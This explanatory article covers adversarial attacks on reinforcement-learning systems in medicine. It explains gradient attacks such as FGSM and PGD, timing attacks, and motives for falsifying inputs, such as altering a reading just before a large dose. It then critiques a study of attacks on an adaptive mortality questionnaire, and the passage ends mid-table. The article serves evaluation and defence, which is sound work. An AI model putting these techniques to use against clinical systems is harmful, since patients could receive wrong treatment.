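# Adversarial robustness of reinforcement-learning systems in medical decision support

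## How a learned policy makes medical decisions, and how its inputs can be attacked

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving sound outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. In medicine, it is a concern for software that reads scans or scores risk, and for systems that learn to make decisions by reinforcement learning (RL). RL trains a system through rewards to choose a sequence of actions, each of which affects its next input. Researchers have built RL systems that recommend fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, adjust ventilators, plan radiotherapy, set insulin doses and pick the next question in a health questionnaire.

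*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers et al., 2019) dates the first formal description of adversarial attacks to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers reworded messages to get past filters. Researchers later found the same weakness in image-recognition networks, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot et al., 2017) demonstrated it in systems trained with RL to play video games. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) fooled three medical image classifiers, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. The melanoma classifier rated a photograph of a harmless mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. It then rated an altered copy as malignant with 100% confidence, although a person could not see any difference between the two images.

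### One patient as a Markov decision process

A learned system might recommend the insulin rate for an intensive-care patient on a continuous drip. The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.

The state is the patient's true condition at this moment: blood sugar, insulin sensitivity and the food still in the stomach. The system never has all of this information and instead receives an observation, which may be inaccurate. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) uses a simulated version of this task in which the observation contains the current glucose value, the current drip rate, the time of day and any carbohydrate eaten since the last observation. The action is the new drip rate. The transition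 probabilities describe how likely each next state is, given the current state and action.

The reward expresses the doctor's aim as a number. In Frost and colleagues' simulation, it is positive while glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL and negative outside that range, with a penalty of 10,000 points if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600. According to *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), clinical systems usually combine quick rewards, such as for an improvement in a severity score, with late ones, such as for survival.

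The policy is the learned rule that maps an observation to an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of future rewards,

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Many systems get there by estimating a Q-value for every action: the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards.

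An invented example shows why later rewards matter. Let γ be 0.9 and suppose the patient's sugar is slightly high. Raising the drip gives a reward of 1 now, 0 at the next step and −5 at the step after, when the sugar drops too low. Its Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × (−5) = −3.05. Leaving the drip alone gives rewards of 0, 1 and 1, for a Q-value of 1.71. The policy therefore leaves the drip alone, even though raising it gives a higher reward at the first step. Both Q-values depend on the sugar reading, so if the reading is false, they are calculated for a condition the patient does not have.

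### Diagnosing, treating and classifying

An ordinary classifier receives its whole input at once, such as a complete photograph or record, and returns one label. Perera and colleagues contrast predicting what will happen with deciding what to do, which is the task of RL. RL systems also differ from one another in a way that affects what a false input can do.

An adaptive diagnostic system chooses its next question or test from the answers so far and decides when to stop. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) represents the system's state as two lists of equal length. One holds the answers, and the other, called the mask, holds a 1 for each question already asked and a 0 for each question still open. An action either asks an open question or gives a diagnosis, and the reward favours accurate diagnoses reached with few questions. Asking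 a question changes the information available to the system but not the patient's condition.

A treatment system gives a dose or waits, and any dose it gives changes the patient before the next observation. A wrong dose therefore has a direct physical effect that a wrong diagnostic question does not, although a wrong final diagnosis can still lead to harm through the treatment that follows.

### Perturbations and their budgets

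A perturbation is a change to the observation, whether an attacker chose it or an error produced it. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who adds a change δ to the true observation o, so that the policy picks its action from o + δ. The next state then depends on that action and the true current state. For the patient on the drip, a false glucose value doesn't directly change blood sugar, and it causes harm only through the dose the policy chooses.

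Researchers limit the size of the perturbation δ because, without a limit, anyone could fool a system by replacing one patient's record with another's. This limit is called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). It is measured in a stated norm, which is a rule for combining several changes into one measure of size.

An attacker might alter three features of a patient with suspected sepsis, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: blood pressure, lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) and heart rate. Suppose the attacker lowers blood pressure by 0.05 and raises the other two by 0.05. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, here 0.05. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.087. If the attacker instead raises lactate alone by 0.08, both norms equal 0.08. An L-infinity budget, or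 limit, of 0.05 therefore allows only the first attack, while an L2 budget of 0.08 allows only the second. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker limited by it can concentrate the whole change in a few features. Huang and colleagues found that attacks limited by the L1 norm did the most damage to their game-playing policies at a comparable budget, with large changes to only a few pixels.

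Units matter as much as the norm. If a blood-pressure range of 60 to 200 mmHg is scaled to 0–1, a change of 0.05 is 7 mmHg, an ordinary difference between two cuff readings. If a lactate range of 0 to 20 mmol/L is scaled the same way, a change of 0.05 is 1 mmol/L, which can turn a normal result into an abnormal one. A numerically small budget may therefore allow a clinically large change, and two studies with the same ε may have allowed quite different changes.

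### The fast gradient sign method

An input altered on purpose, within a budget, so that the system gives a wrong output is an adversarial example. The simplest common recipe for making one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Its formula is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the input, θ stands for the model's internal parameters, y is the output the model should give, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss changes as each feature increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

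A linear score makes the step easy to follow. Suppose a system recommends a drug to raise blood pressure whenever

score = −2 × (blood pressure) + 3 × (lactate) + 1 × (heart rate)

exceeds 0.9. The patient above scores −1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.7 and gets no drug. With ε = 0.05, an attacker who wants the drug given follows the signs of the weights and submits 0.45, 0.35 and 0.85. The score rises by 0.05 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.30, to 1.0, and the recommendation flips. Of the eight ways to move all three features up or down by 0.05, only this one crosses the line.

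Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, although not linear, behave linearly enough under small input changes for the attack to work. Huang and colleagues applied it to a trained policy by assuming that the policy's preferred action is the right one and changing the input to make that action less likely.

The linear case also shows why an attack does more damage than random noise. With n features of equal weight, the effects of directed changes add up in proportion to n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their effect grows only with √n, which gives the attacker an advantage of about √n. For a game screen of 42 by 42 pixels, that is a factor of 42. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) used screens of that size for the game Pong and found FGSM orders of magnitude more effective than noise. For an insulin controller with four inputs, the factor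 is only 2. An attacker therefore gains less from altering a short medical record than from altering an image, and ordinary measurement error in the record comes closer to the worst case.

Later work often uses two refinements. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the input back whenever it leaves the budget. Optimisation-based attacks search for the smallest change that produces the output the attacker wants, and the best known is the Carlini and Wagner attack.

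All of these are white-box attacks, meaning they need access to the model's internal parameters, in this case to compute its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access but can train a substitute model on the same task and create perturbations for it that may also work on the original. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on four Atari games and three training algorithms. With full access, changing each pixel by 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more, even though storing the image in the usual 8-bit format would erase a change that small. Perturbations created with a substitute did less damage, especially when the attacker did not know the training algorithm, but they still lowered the score considerably in most games.

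### What a sequence of decisions adds

Suppose a man with heart disease falsely answers "no" to an early question about chest pain. An adaptive questionnaire may then turn to other topics and never ask whether he gets breathless on the stairs. Even if he answers every later question honestly, the diagnosis can be wrong because that symptom is missing. Liu warns that a false answer can make the system skip important symptoms in this way. A classifier that always receives all the answers would at least have the one about breathlessness.

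In treatment, an error carries over to later decisions by changing the patient's condition. A falsely low glucose reading leads the policy to cut insulin, the patient's actual glucose rises, and the next decision starts from a sicker patient even if the next reading is correct. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this compounding across decisions as what separates attacks on RL from attacks on ordinary prediction.

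An attacker can also choose when to alter observations. Over L steps there are 2ᴸ ways to choose which observations to alter, more than a million for a 20-question interview. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) avoided searching through them all. At each step they subtracted the probability of the policy's least likely action from that of its most likely action, first converting Q-values to probabilities for policies that use them. A large difference indicates that the choice of action matters a lot to the outcome, so they altered observations only then. In Pong, for example, the difference is small when the ball is far from the paddle. Across five Atari games, this did as much damage as altering every frame, with a quarter as many alterations. In medicine, an attacker could leave a stable patient's readings alone for hours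 and falsify only the one just before a large dose, which would leave very little evidence of tampering.

An attacker can also steer the player toward a chosen state or goal instead of just lowering its score. Lin and colleagues also planned sequences of false frames that led the player to a state they had chosen, and succeeded more than 70% of the time. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) trained a second network to alter the screen so that a Pong player pursued the attacker's goal of hitting the middle fifth of the opponent's line. They did not change the player's own parameters. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), crediting Zhang and colleagues, explains that finding the most damaging sequence of perturbations against a fixed policy is itself an MDP. The attacker can therefore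 use RL to find a strategy instead of devising one by hand.

The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts changes to observations among the most studied attacks in the field. Recent work has mostly reduced what an attacker must know. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the source of the three-step mechanism above, needs only recordings of the task done safely, which can come from a different system. The attacker uses them to build a substitute policy and a model of the safety limits, without knowing the victim's parameters or gradients and without querying it. Defences have also improved, chiefly through adversarial training, in which a policy practises against an opponent that picks damaging disturbances. But they remain incomplete. *On the Tension Between Optimality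 and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Korkmaz that even the best robust game-playing policies of the time remained susceptible to some perturbations. These results come from games and robots. They show which attacks on a policy are technically possible, but a hospital's data feed may be easier or harder to reach than a game screen.

### Attack, poisoning, error and shift

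People often confuse four faults that can make a policy act wrongly on a patient's glucose. In an input attack, the policy is sound, but someone changes a reading of 60 mg/dL to 160 before it reaches the policy. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training records, and the finished policy then gives bad doses even when the readings are accurate. Random measurement error involves no attacker; the sensor might show 66 mg/dL when the true value is 60. Under distribution shift, every reading may be accurate, but the patients, or the way a ward takes its measurements, differ from those in the training data.

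A good result against one of these is little evidence of how a policy will do against the others. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues describe adversarial examples as filling a comparatively small part of the range of possible inputs, and in a 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues put the odds of such a pattern arising by chance near zero. A policy can therefore pass a test with a thousand noisy readings and still fail on one reading chosen by an attacker.

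Distribution shift can do serious damage without an attacker. Frost and colleagues trained three RL algorithms on records from a simulator of type 1 diabetes. In one version of the records, they averaged the data into four-hour blocks, as is common in this research, although decisions in the simulated ward came at irregular times. Policies trained on the averaged records did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records, and worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. The usual check on stored records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies trained on averaged records then achieved.

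### Who would alter a medical input

Anyone who supplies the data can carry out this kind of attack without breaking into the model or the computers that run it. In medicine, that includes doctors, billing staff, device makers, trial sponsors and patients.

Finlayson and colleagues document financial motives best. They put medical fraud at $250 billion and describe upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, as rampant. Insurers already screen claims with software, so staff who learn which combinations of codes get through are probing an algorithm by hand. Some of this is hard to call fraud, because the codes submitted can all be true. For example, the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers tended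 to refuse claims that combined it with obesity.

Other motives in the article are hypothetical. A doctor convinced that a patient needs an opioid might type phrases chosen to satisfy an automated prescription check. A company might add a calculated disturbance to a drug trial's post-treatment scans if regulators accepted an algorithm's reading as the measure of success.

A saboteur wants to harm the patient and probably needs access to a sensor or a data link. Treatment systems are the natural target because a false reading can affect a dose within minutes. Patients can also supply false inputs themselves, for example by understating their drinking or denying that they smoke, out of embarrassment or fear of an insurer. Such a patient computes no gradient and may not mean to deceive a machine, but the false answer enters an adaptive questionnaire just as an attacker's would. Finlayson and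 colleagues suggest, among other remedies, storing a digital fingerprint of data when it is captured. This reveals later tampering but cannot detect an answer that was already false when the patient gave it.

According to the same article, as of March 2019 no cutting-edge adversarial attack had yet come to light in health care, though cruder manipulation of the billing kind was extremely common. The article does not cover the years since. Even for that time, the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none had happened, because specialists often disagree about the true diagnosis in borderline cases, and someone who altered only those cases would be difficult to catch.

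### How far reinforcement learning has reached patients

Patients still have little direct exposure to RL policies. In a September 2026 review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao concludes that most reported progress remains far from routine care and that most of the literature covers policies developed and judged on past records. Frost and colleagues found that, of 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026 that trained RL on stored health data, 45 evaluated the result only on past records, two used a simulator and three ran a prospective trial in people.

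Those three trials concerned brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, blood-sugar control in type 2 diabetes, and pelvic-floor training for men with incontinence after prostate surgery. The last was a pilot. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (2026), Fan and colleagues rewarded their system for completed exercises and steady adherence. They left leakage and symptom scores out of the reward because these respond too slowly and unevenly.

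Low-risk uses have advanced furthest. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from a large randomised trial of an exercise coach. The team included researchers from Google and the health company Verily. Zhao notes that phone-based studies randomise more often than treatment studies, since a badly timed message is less risky than a wrong dose, but that they often measure short-term behaviour instead of lasting health.

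Treatment policies can be unreliable even without an attack, as research on sepsis, their most popular test case, shows. According to Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026), Shengpu Tang and colleagues found that the large majority of RL papers on sepsis over the past decade, their own included, had misaligned the timing of their data, so that the system sometimes used a later event to predict an earlier one. In simulation, policies with this flaw recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. An attack experiment on such a policy measures how far altered inputs move the recommendation, but because the original recommendation may already be wrong, this doesn't show how far they move the patient from good care.

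## An adaptive health questionnaire under attack

Liu, an independent researcher, attacked a questionnaire that predicts whether a person will die within four years. Altering people's answers changed the prediction in 33% to 65% of cases on average, depending on the attack method. Liu calls the study the first comprehensive evaluation of attacks on RL-based medical questionnaires. The results give good reason to think the predictions are fragile, but the percentages include changes that no patient could make, and most of the changes probably concern people who were never at high risk.

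### How the questionnaire works

Liu attacked a copy of AdaptiveFS, a system that Shaham, Zahavy and colleagues (2020) described in *Learning to Ask Medical Questions using Reinforcement Learning*. They built it from the US government's annual National Health Interview Survey and from death records linked to the answers. They kept the 50 of 932 columns of survey data that contributed most to the predictions of XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees.

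Most of these columns hold a yes or a no. A survey question with several possible answers becomes several columns, so the 50 columns come from 41 survey items. Self-rated health, for example, takes up four columns, from "excellent" to "poor".

An interview starts with the person's age, sex and race already filled in. One network then estimates a Q-value for each column that is still empty and for the option of stopping, and the system takes the option with the highest value. When it stops, a second network, the guesser, converts the answers and the mask into a score between 0 and 1 for death within four years. In the published examples, a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of death.

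The reward for stopping is the probability that the guesser assigns to the true outcome. Each question also earns a small random reward between 0 and 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the probability is currently 0.8, stopping now earns 0.8, while asking one useless question first earns 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.81 on average. The original reward therefore does little to keep the questionnaire short, apart from a cap on the number of questions. In Liu's copy the random rewards average zero, so asking a useless question lowers the expected return.

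Because the guesser sets the reward, any change in the guesser also changes what the question network is learning to do. After training the guesser on complete records, Shaham and colleagues therefore trained the two networks alternately, keeping one fixed while the other learned for 1,000 interviews. Without this alternation, the system's AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.834. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who died gets a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

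Fewer than 5% of the people in the survey died within four years, but Shaham and colleagues drew half of the training interviews from this group, so a score read as a probability overstates the risk of death. In Liu's data, 4.5 people died for every 95.5 who survived. If the scores fit the training data well, multiplying the odds by 4.5/95.5 converts a score into a real risk. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a risk of 4.5%, the survey average, so "high risk" here means little more than above-average risk. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a risk of about 30%.

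The sample interviews in Shaham and colleagues' paper show how much the questioning varies. The system asked an 83-year-old man nothing and gave him a score of 0.906. Two men aged 21 and 26 both said they had received no home care in the past year, and the system then asked each whether he was limited in any way. It next asked the younger man, who said yes, about liver disease and difficulty going out, and the older man, who said no, about walking and diabetes. Their final scores were 0.339 and 0.169 respectively, so the system predicted survival for both, but the younger man died within four years.

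### Liu's experiment

Liu rebuilt the system with survey data from 2005 to 2011, covering 182,630 people, of whom 4.5% died within four years. Liu trained the copy on the first five years and tested it on the last two, which included 60,611 people. The copy could ask up to eight questions and asked 4.2 on average. Its AUC was 0.86, close to the original's. Its accuracy was 89%, but a rule that called everyone low-risk would score 95.5% while missing every death.

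For the attacks, Liu picked 1,000 people at random from those the copy had classified correctly. The attacker had full access to the networks, which Liu concedes would be hard to get in practice. Liu used six methods to try to push the prediction into the opposite class, each at budgets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three were FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack. The other three were the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which takes many small steps, as PGD does; DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction; and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. The table gives Liu's attack success rates and the average time per attack.

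| Attack | Average | Lowest | Highest | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33% | 18% | 57% | 0.06 |
| BIM | 40% | 22% | 67% | 0.33 |
| PGD | 45% | 23% | 72% | 0.88 |
| DeepFool | 49% | 28% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 54% | 28% | 85% | 18 |
| AutoAttack | 65% | 37% | 91% | 47 |

According to Liu, success rose steadily with the budget, so the lowest figure in each row is for a budget of 0.1 and the highest is for a budget of 2.0. The averages weight all seven budgets equally.

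AutoAttack did best, but Liu defines it in two ways. The methods section gives the standard version, which combines four attacks, including two refined forms of PGD. The appendix instead combines FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack. A combination normally succeeds whenever any of its members does. If Liu ran the second version, it would almost automatically rank first in the table, and the 65% would be the combined result of three familiar attacks rather than the result of a stronger method.

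A rate measured on 1,000 people must be a multiple of 0.1%, yet Liu's lowest rate for FGSM is 18.36% and the highest for AutoAttack is 91.09%. Averaging over repeated runs could produce such figures, but Liu does not say that these are averages.

### Keeping the altered answers plausible

An attack would be easy to spot if it produced an implausible record, such as one of a pregnant man, so Liu wrote 247 rules that an altered record must satisfy. Some limit physiological values, preserve correlations between features, or check consistency over time and with age and sex. Others are if-then rules, such as that a person with diabetes should have raised glucose, or that a pregnant person should be a woman aged 15 to 50.

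A repair algorithm enforces the rules. It lists the rules that the altered record breaks, changes each offending value to one its rule permits, and checks whether the change has broken any other rule. It repeats this until the record passes. If it stops making progress, it looks for the record closest to the attacked version that satisfies every rule. That record is not necessarily close to the true one, so a repair made after a one-step attack could take the record outside the budget.

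In one of Liu's examples, the attack lowers a 25-year-old's body mass index (BMI) from 35, which is obese, to 18, which is underweight. A rule rejects the drop as too sudden, and the repair sets the BMI to 22.5, so the record still gives an obese patient a normal weight. A clinician who saw only the attacked record would find a thin 25-year-old unremarkable, because the change looks implausible only to someone who also knows the true BMI.

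Many of the rules need values that the 50 columns don't contain, such as glucose, blood pressure and temperature. Liu lists one column as "currently pregnant", but under the coding that Shaham and colleagues used, it marks people whose answer to the pregnancy question is missing. Of the four repairs that Liu describes, only the BMI example fits the columns. The other three change a man's pregnancy status, a diabetic's glucose reading and the severity of a lung disease. For lung disease, the survey columns record only whether a doctor ever diagnosed emphysema.

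Some limits would also reject real patients. Liu caps systolic blood pressure at 140 mmHg for anyone under 60, which excludes many people with untreated hypertension. The cap would also exclude a rise from 120 to 144, which Liu elsewhere gives as an example of a plausible change.

Liu's abstract reports a 97.6% success rate in producing clinically plausible records. This is the share of experimental configurations, each pairing one attack with one budget, that passed the first check, on limits (41 of 42). Only 35 passed the check on correlations, and 40 (95.2%) passed every check after automatic repair. Each configuration covers 1,000 people, and Liu does not report how many of their records passed individually. A correlation describes a group and cannot be calculated from one person's answers, so a group can pass the correlation check even if it contains some impossible records.

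### What the budgets allow

Liu scaled every column to run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 2.0 lets an attacker replace any value with any other. For age, which runs from 18 to 85 in Liu's examples, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of about 3 years, 0.3 allows 10 years, and 2.0 allows 67.

At the largest budget, the attacker can replace one person's answers with another's. A successful attack then shows only that different answers would have led to the opposite prediction, which is true of any useful questionnaire. Three of the seven budgets allow changes of at least half the range, and they count as much in the averages as the three smallest.

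Liu acknowledges that a change of 2.0 would probably be noticed and describes it as a worst case. The appendix still argues that this budget is medically plausible, but its examples use changes of only 0.3 to 0.5. One example raises a patient's age from 45 to 55, which Liu attributes to ageing or measurement uncertainty, although a clinic is unlikely to get a patient's age wrong by ten years.

The methods also use different norms. FGSM and BIM limit the largest change to any one column, while DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack limit the straight-line distance from the original input. With 50 columns, a limit of 0.5 on each allows a straight-line distance of up to 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5, so the same number is a much looser limit for FGSM. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack did better despite their tighter limit, so the difference in norms doesn't explain their lead, but it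 makes the size of that lead hard to interpret.

The number of answers the attacks changed is also unclear. Liu reports an average straight-line distance of about 0.9 for every method. FGSM moves each column by the full budget, so across 50 columns and seven budgets its average distance should be about 6.3, before the limits on values and the repairs reduce it. Moving one column by the average budget would produce a distance of roughly 0.9. The mask, the limits and the repairs may have cancelled most of the changes, or the figure may measure something else. The number of changed answers matters in practice because one false answer is far easier to arrange than fifty.

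Liu compares the success rates with the 15% to 25% that the study attributes to Finlayson and colleagues' work on medical images, and infers that models for tabular data are more vulnerable. The comparison is weak because an attack on an image has to remain invisible, while Liu's larger budgets can replace most of a record.

### Answers that nobody can give

A yes/no column in Liu's data holds either −1 or 1. An attack with a budget of 0.1 can change a "no" from −1 to −0.9, which is 5% of the way to "yes". The network accepts this number, but no patient can give that answer. Liu describes no step that rounds altered answers to valid ones, and the limits on values allow −0.9 because it lies between −1 and 1.

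With rounding, a yes/no answer would flip only if the attack moved it by more than 1, so none of these answers could change at the five budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. An attacker could alter only the few numerical columns, such as age, BMI and days spent in bed. Even some of those are not purely numerical. In one sample interview, the answer for weekly sessions of vigorous exercise is 95, which is evidently a code and not a count. Lowering it to 85 would produce a meaningless value.

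A gradient attack can also produce contradictory answers to questions that take up several columns. It treats the columns for "excellent" and "poor" health as separate inputs, so it can raise both at once.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 systematic review, sorts such requirements into three kinds. Some features, such as age or blood type, must not change. Values must have a valid type, range and coding. Features must also be consistent with one another, a requirement researchers enforce least often, probably because it is complex. Most of Liu's effort went into this third kind, but the attacks could still alter age and sex, and apparently produced fractional answers to yes/no questions.

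An experiment on computer-network traffic gives some idea of how much rounding can matter. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran two standard attacks on an intrusion-detection classifier, using 1,000 records. They ran the attacks first without restrictions, then with a final step that rounded values that must be whole numbers and left exactly one category active in each group. The share of predictions that changed fell from 81.8% to 42.9% for one attack and from 68.8% to 9.4% for the other.

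These drops do not apply directly to the questionnaire, because the unrestricted attacks put values above 200,000 into columns that should hold 0 or 1, and Liu's budgets and limits prevent such extreme values. Silva and colleagues also tested an attack designed for tables, which changes categories to other valid categories from the start, and it altered 89.2% of the predictions. A low success rate after rounding may therefore mean only that the attack was badly suited to the data.

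*CaFA* (2025), an attack method for databases, adapts its attack to such data. If the target network represents each category as a point in space, CaFA moves the point in the most damaging direction and then picks the nearest real category. It does this at every step instead of once at the end, so each step starts from a possible record. Attacks that ignored the database's rules seldom produced records that were both possible and successful. Nobody has reported applying such a method to AdaptiveFS, so its vulnerability to valid false answers could be well below Liu's figures or close to them.

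### Whose predictions changed

Liu's success rates combine false negatives, in which a high-risk person appears low-risk, with false positives. The two errors harm patients in different ways, and readers can learn very little about false negatives from the published rates.

Liu chose the 1,000 people at random from those the system had classified correctly. In the survey, 4.5% of people died within four years, and the system classified 89% of people correctly. Even if it had identified every death, people who died would make up only 4.5/89, or 5.1%, of the correct cases. If the sample kept the survey's mix, at most about 51 of the 1,000 were true high-risk cases. The real number was probably lower, since a system with an AUC of 0.86 misses some deaths.

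Every success rate in the table could come from an attack that hides all 51 high-risk people or from one that hides none of them. FGSM's lowest rate, 18%, amounts to about 184 changed predictions, which could include all 51. AutoAttack's highest rate, 91%, still leaves about 89 predictions unchanged, and all 51 could be among those.

If at most 51 of the 184 changes were false negatives, at least 133 were false positives, and their share was larger at higher success rates. If so, Liu mainly measured how easily an attacker can make a low-risk person look high-risk. A sample with equal numbers of both groups would have avoided the problem, and the test years contain about 2,700 deaths to draw on.

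### What the attacks do establish

The smallest budget, a change of at most 0.1 per column, gave the most informative results. It reversed between 18% and 37% of correct predictions, depending on the method. Many of these changes relied on fractional answers, so a patient could not carry them out, but they do suggest that many correct predictions lie close to the dividing line. One example, from the sample interviews that Shaham and colleagues published, is a 48-year-old woman who scored 0.437 and survived.

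A false answer moves a column much further than 0.1. Suppose the attack altered only what the guesser can see, about seven columns in a typical interview, counting age, sex and race. If the score were linear with equal weights, moving all seven by 0.1 would have the same effect as moving one column by 0.7. Changing a single "no" to "yes" moves that column by 2, nearly three times as much. This argument is rough, because the guesser is not linear and its columns do not matter equally, but it suggests that one or two well-chosen lies could reverse a substantial share of predictions. A patient could tell those lies without any access to the network.

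Liu did not compare the attack with random changes of the same size. That comparison would have been useful because, with only seven visible columns, the expected advantage of a directed attack over noise is about √7, or 2.6. Ordinary errors in the answers might also have changed some of the predictions that the attack changed at a budget of 0.1.

The data also limit the findings. Liu notes that they come from a population survey, not a clinic, and concern a single task. Clinic patients have a complaint and often a medical record, and their answers might put more or fewer predictions near the decision threshold.

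### The choice of questions remains untested

Liu's FGSM procedure starts with a person's answers and a mask of the questions asked. It computes how the guess depends on the answers, alters them, repairs the record and returns it. The mask stays the same throughout. The question network never receives the false answers, so they cannot affect which questions it chooses. Liu reports the average number of questions for unaltered interviews but not for attacked ones.

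Once the mask is fixed, the guesser is an ordinary classifier with some inputs missing. The experiment therefore hardly tests the distinguishing feature of an adaptive diagnostic system, choosing questions based on earlier answers. Liu's warning that a false answer can make the system skip important symptoms is a reasonable prediction, but no measurement supports it.

Other research on such systems leaves the same gap. Computer scientists call the general problem active feature acquisition. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) describes the standard model, in which asking for a feature always reveals its true value. The model includes uncertainty about answers the system has not yet requested, but not about whether an answer is true. *Towards Robust Active Feature Acquisition* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds a detector for distribution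 shift. It identifies people unlike those in the training data, even when most of their features are unknown, but does not address false answers.

Shaham and colleagues came closest to disturbing the questioning itself. They revealed one extra, randomly chosen answer at the start of each interview, which put the system in situations its own choices would not have led to. The AUC fell only from 0.865 to 0.862. This is mildly reassuring, but the extra answers were true, so the test does not show how the system would handle false ones.

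A direct test would be simple to run. For each person in the test data, a program would simulate the interview, giving one or two false answers and taking the rest from the survey record. After each false answer, the question network would still choose what to ask next. Age and sex would stay true, and every false answer would be one the survey form allows.

Such a test would find the worst case for up to two lies by trying every combination, so it would not need gradients. With eight yes/no questions, there are 8 ways to place one lie and 28 ways to place two. Including the honest interview, that makes 37 interviews per person, or 37,000 for 1,000 people, which an ordinary computer could run quickly. Each numerical question would add a few plausible false values to try. Choosing the false answers at random instead would show how much harm honest mistakes do.

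To isolate the effect of the questioning, the program would run each false answer twice, once with the questions from the honest interview and once with the system choosing questions freely. In an invented example, a high-risk woman scores 0.70 when she answers honestly. If she falsely denies having any limitation and the questions stay the same, her score falls to 0.55, which is still high-risk. If the system chooses freely, it moves on to other subjects and her score falls to 0.40. The lie accounts for 0.15 of the drop and the changed questions for the other 0.15, and only the two together produce a false negative.

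The opposite result is also possible. After the same denial, the system might ask whether she can walk a quarter of a mile, and her honest answer could raise the score back to 0.62. Adaptive questioning would then protect against false answers, at least when later questions cover similar topics.

A fixed questionnaire of the same length would be a useful comparison. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for active feature acquisition, includes fixed feature selections among its baselines. Choosing features separately for each case often worked better, but on some datasets a fixed selection did about as well. If a fixed questionnaire also did about as well here and proved harder to mislead, a hospital would have little reason to accept the extra risk of an adaptive one.

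The survey suits this experiment because it has an answer, or a substitute value for a missing one, in every column for every person, so the simulated patient can respond to whatever the system asks. Hospital records would be harder to use because, as Aronsson and colleagues point out, they contain results only for tests that someone ordered. If a false answer led the system to request a different test, the record might not contain the result.

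## What false negatives and false positives do to patients

An attack success rate does not distinguish false negatives from false positives, which can harm patients in different ways. A false negative may leave a patient untreated, while a false positive may lead to unnecessary tests or drugs.

### From success rates to patients

In the survey behind the questionnaire, 4.5% of people were at high risk, which would be 4,500 in a population of 100,000. Suppose the system identifies 70% of the high-risk people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the others (its specificity). Both figures are illustrative because Liu published neither, but together they give the 89% accuracy that Liu measured.

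Suppose, again for illustration, that an attacker reaches all 100,000 people and reverses 18.36% of the correct outputs, the lowest success rate in Liu's study. The table applies this rate first to both groups equally, then only to the high-risk people whom the system had recognised.

| | No attack | Attack in both directions | Attack that only hides risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 3,150 | 2,570 | 2,570 |
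| False negatives | 1,350 | 1,930 | 1,930 |
| False positives | 9,550 | 25,330 | 9,550 |
| True negatives | 85,950 | 70,170 | 85,950 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 25% | 9% | 21% |
| Accuracy | 89.1% | 72.7% | 88.5% |

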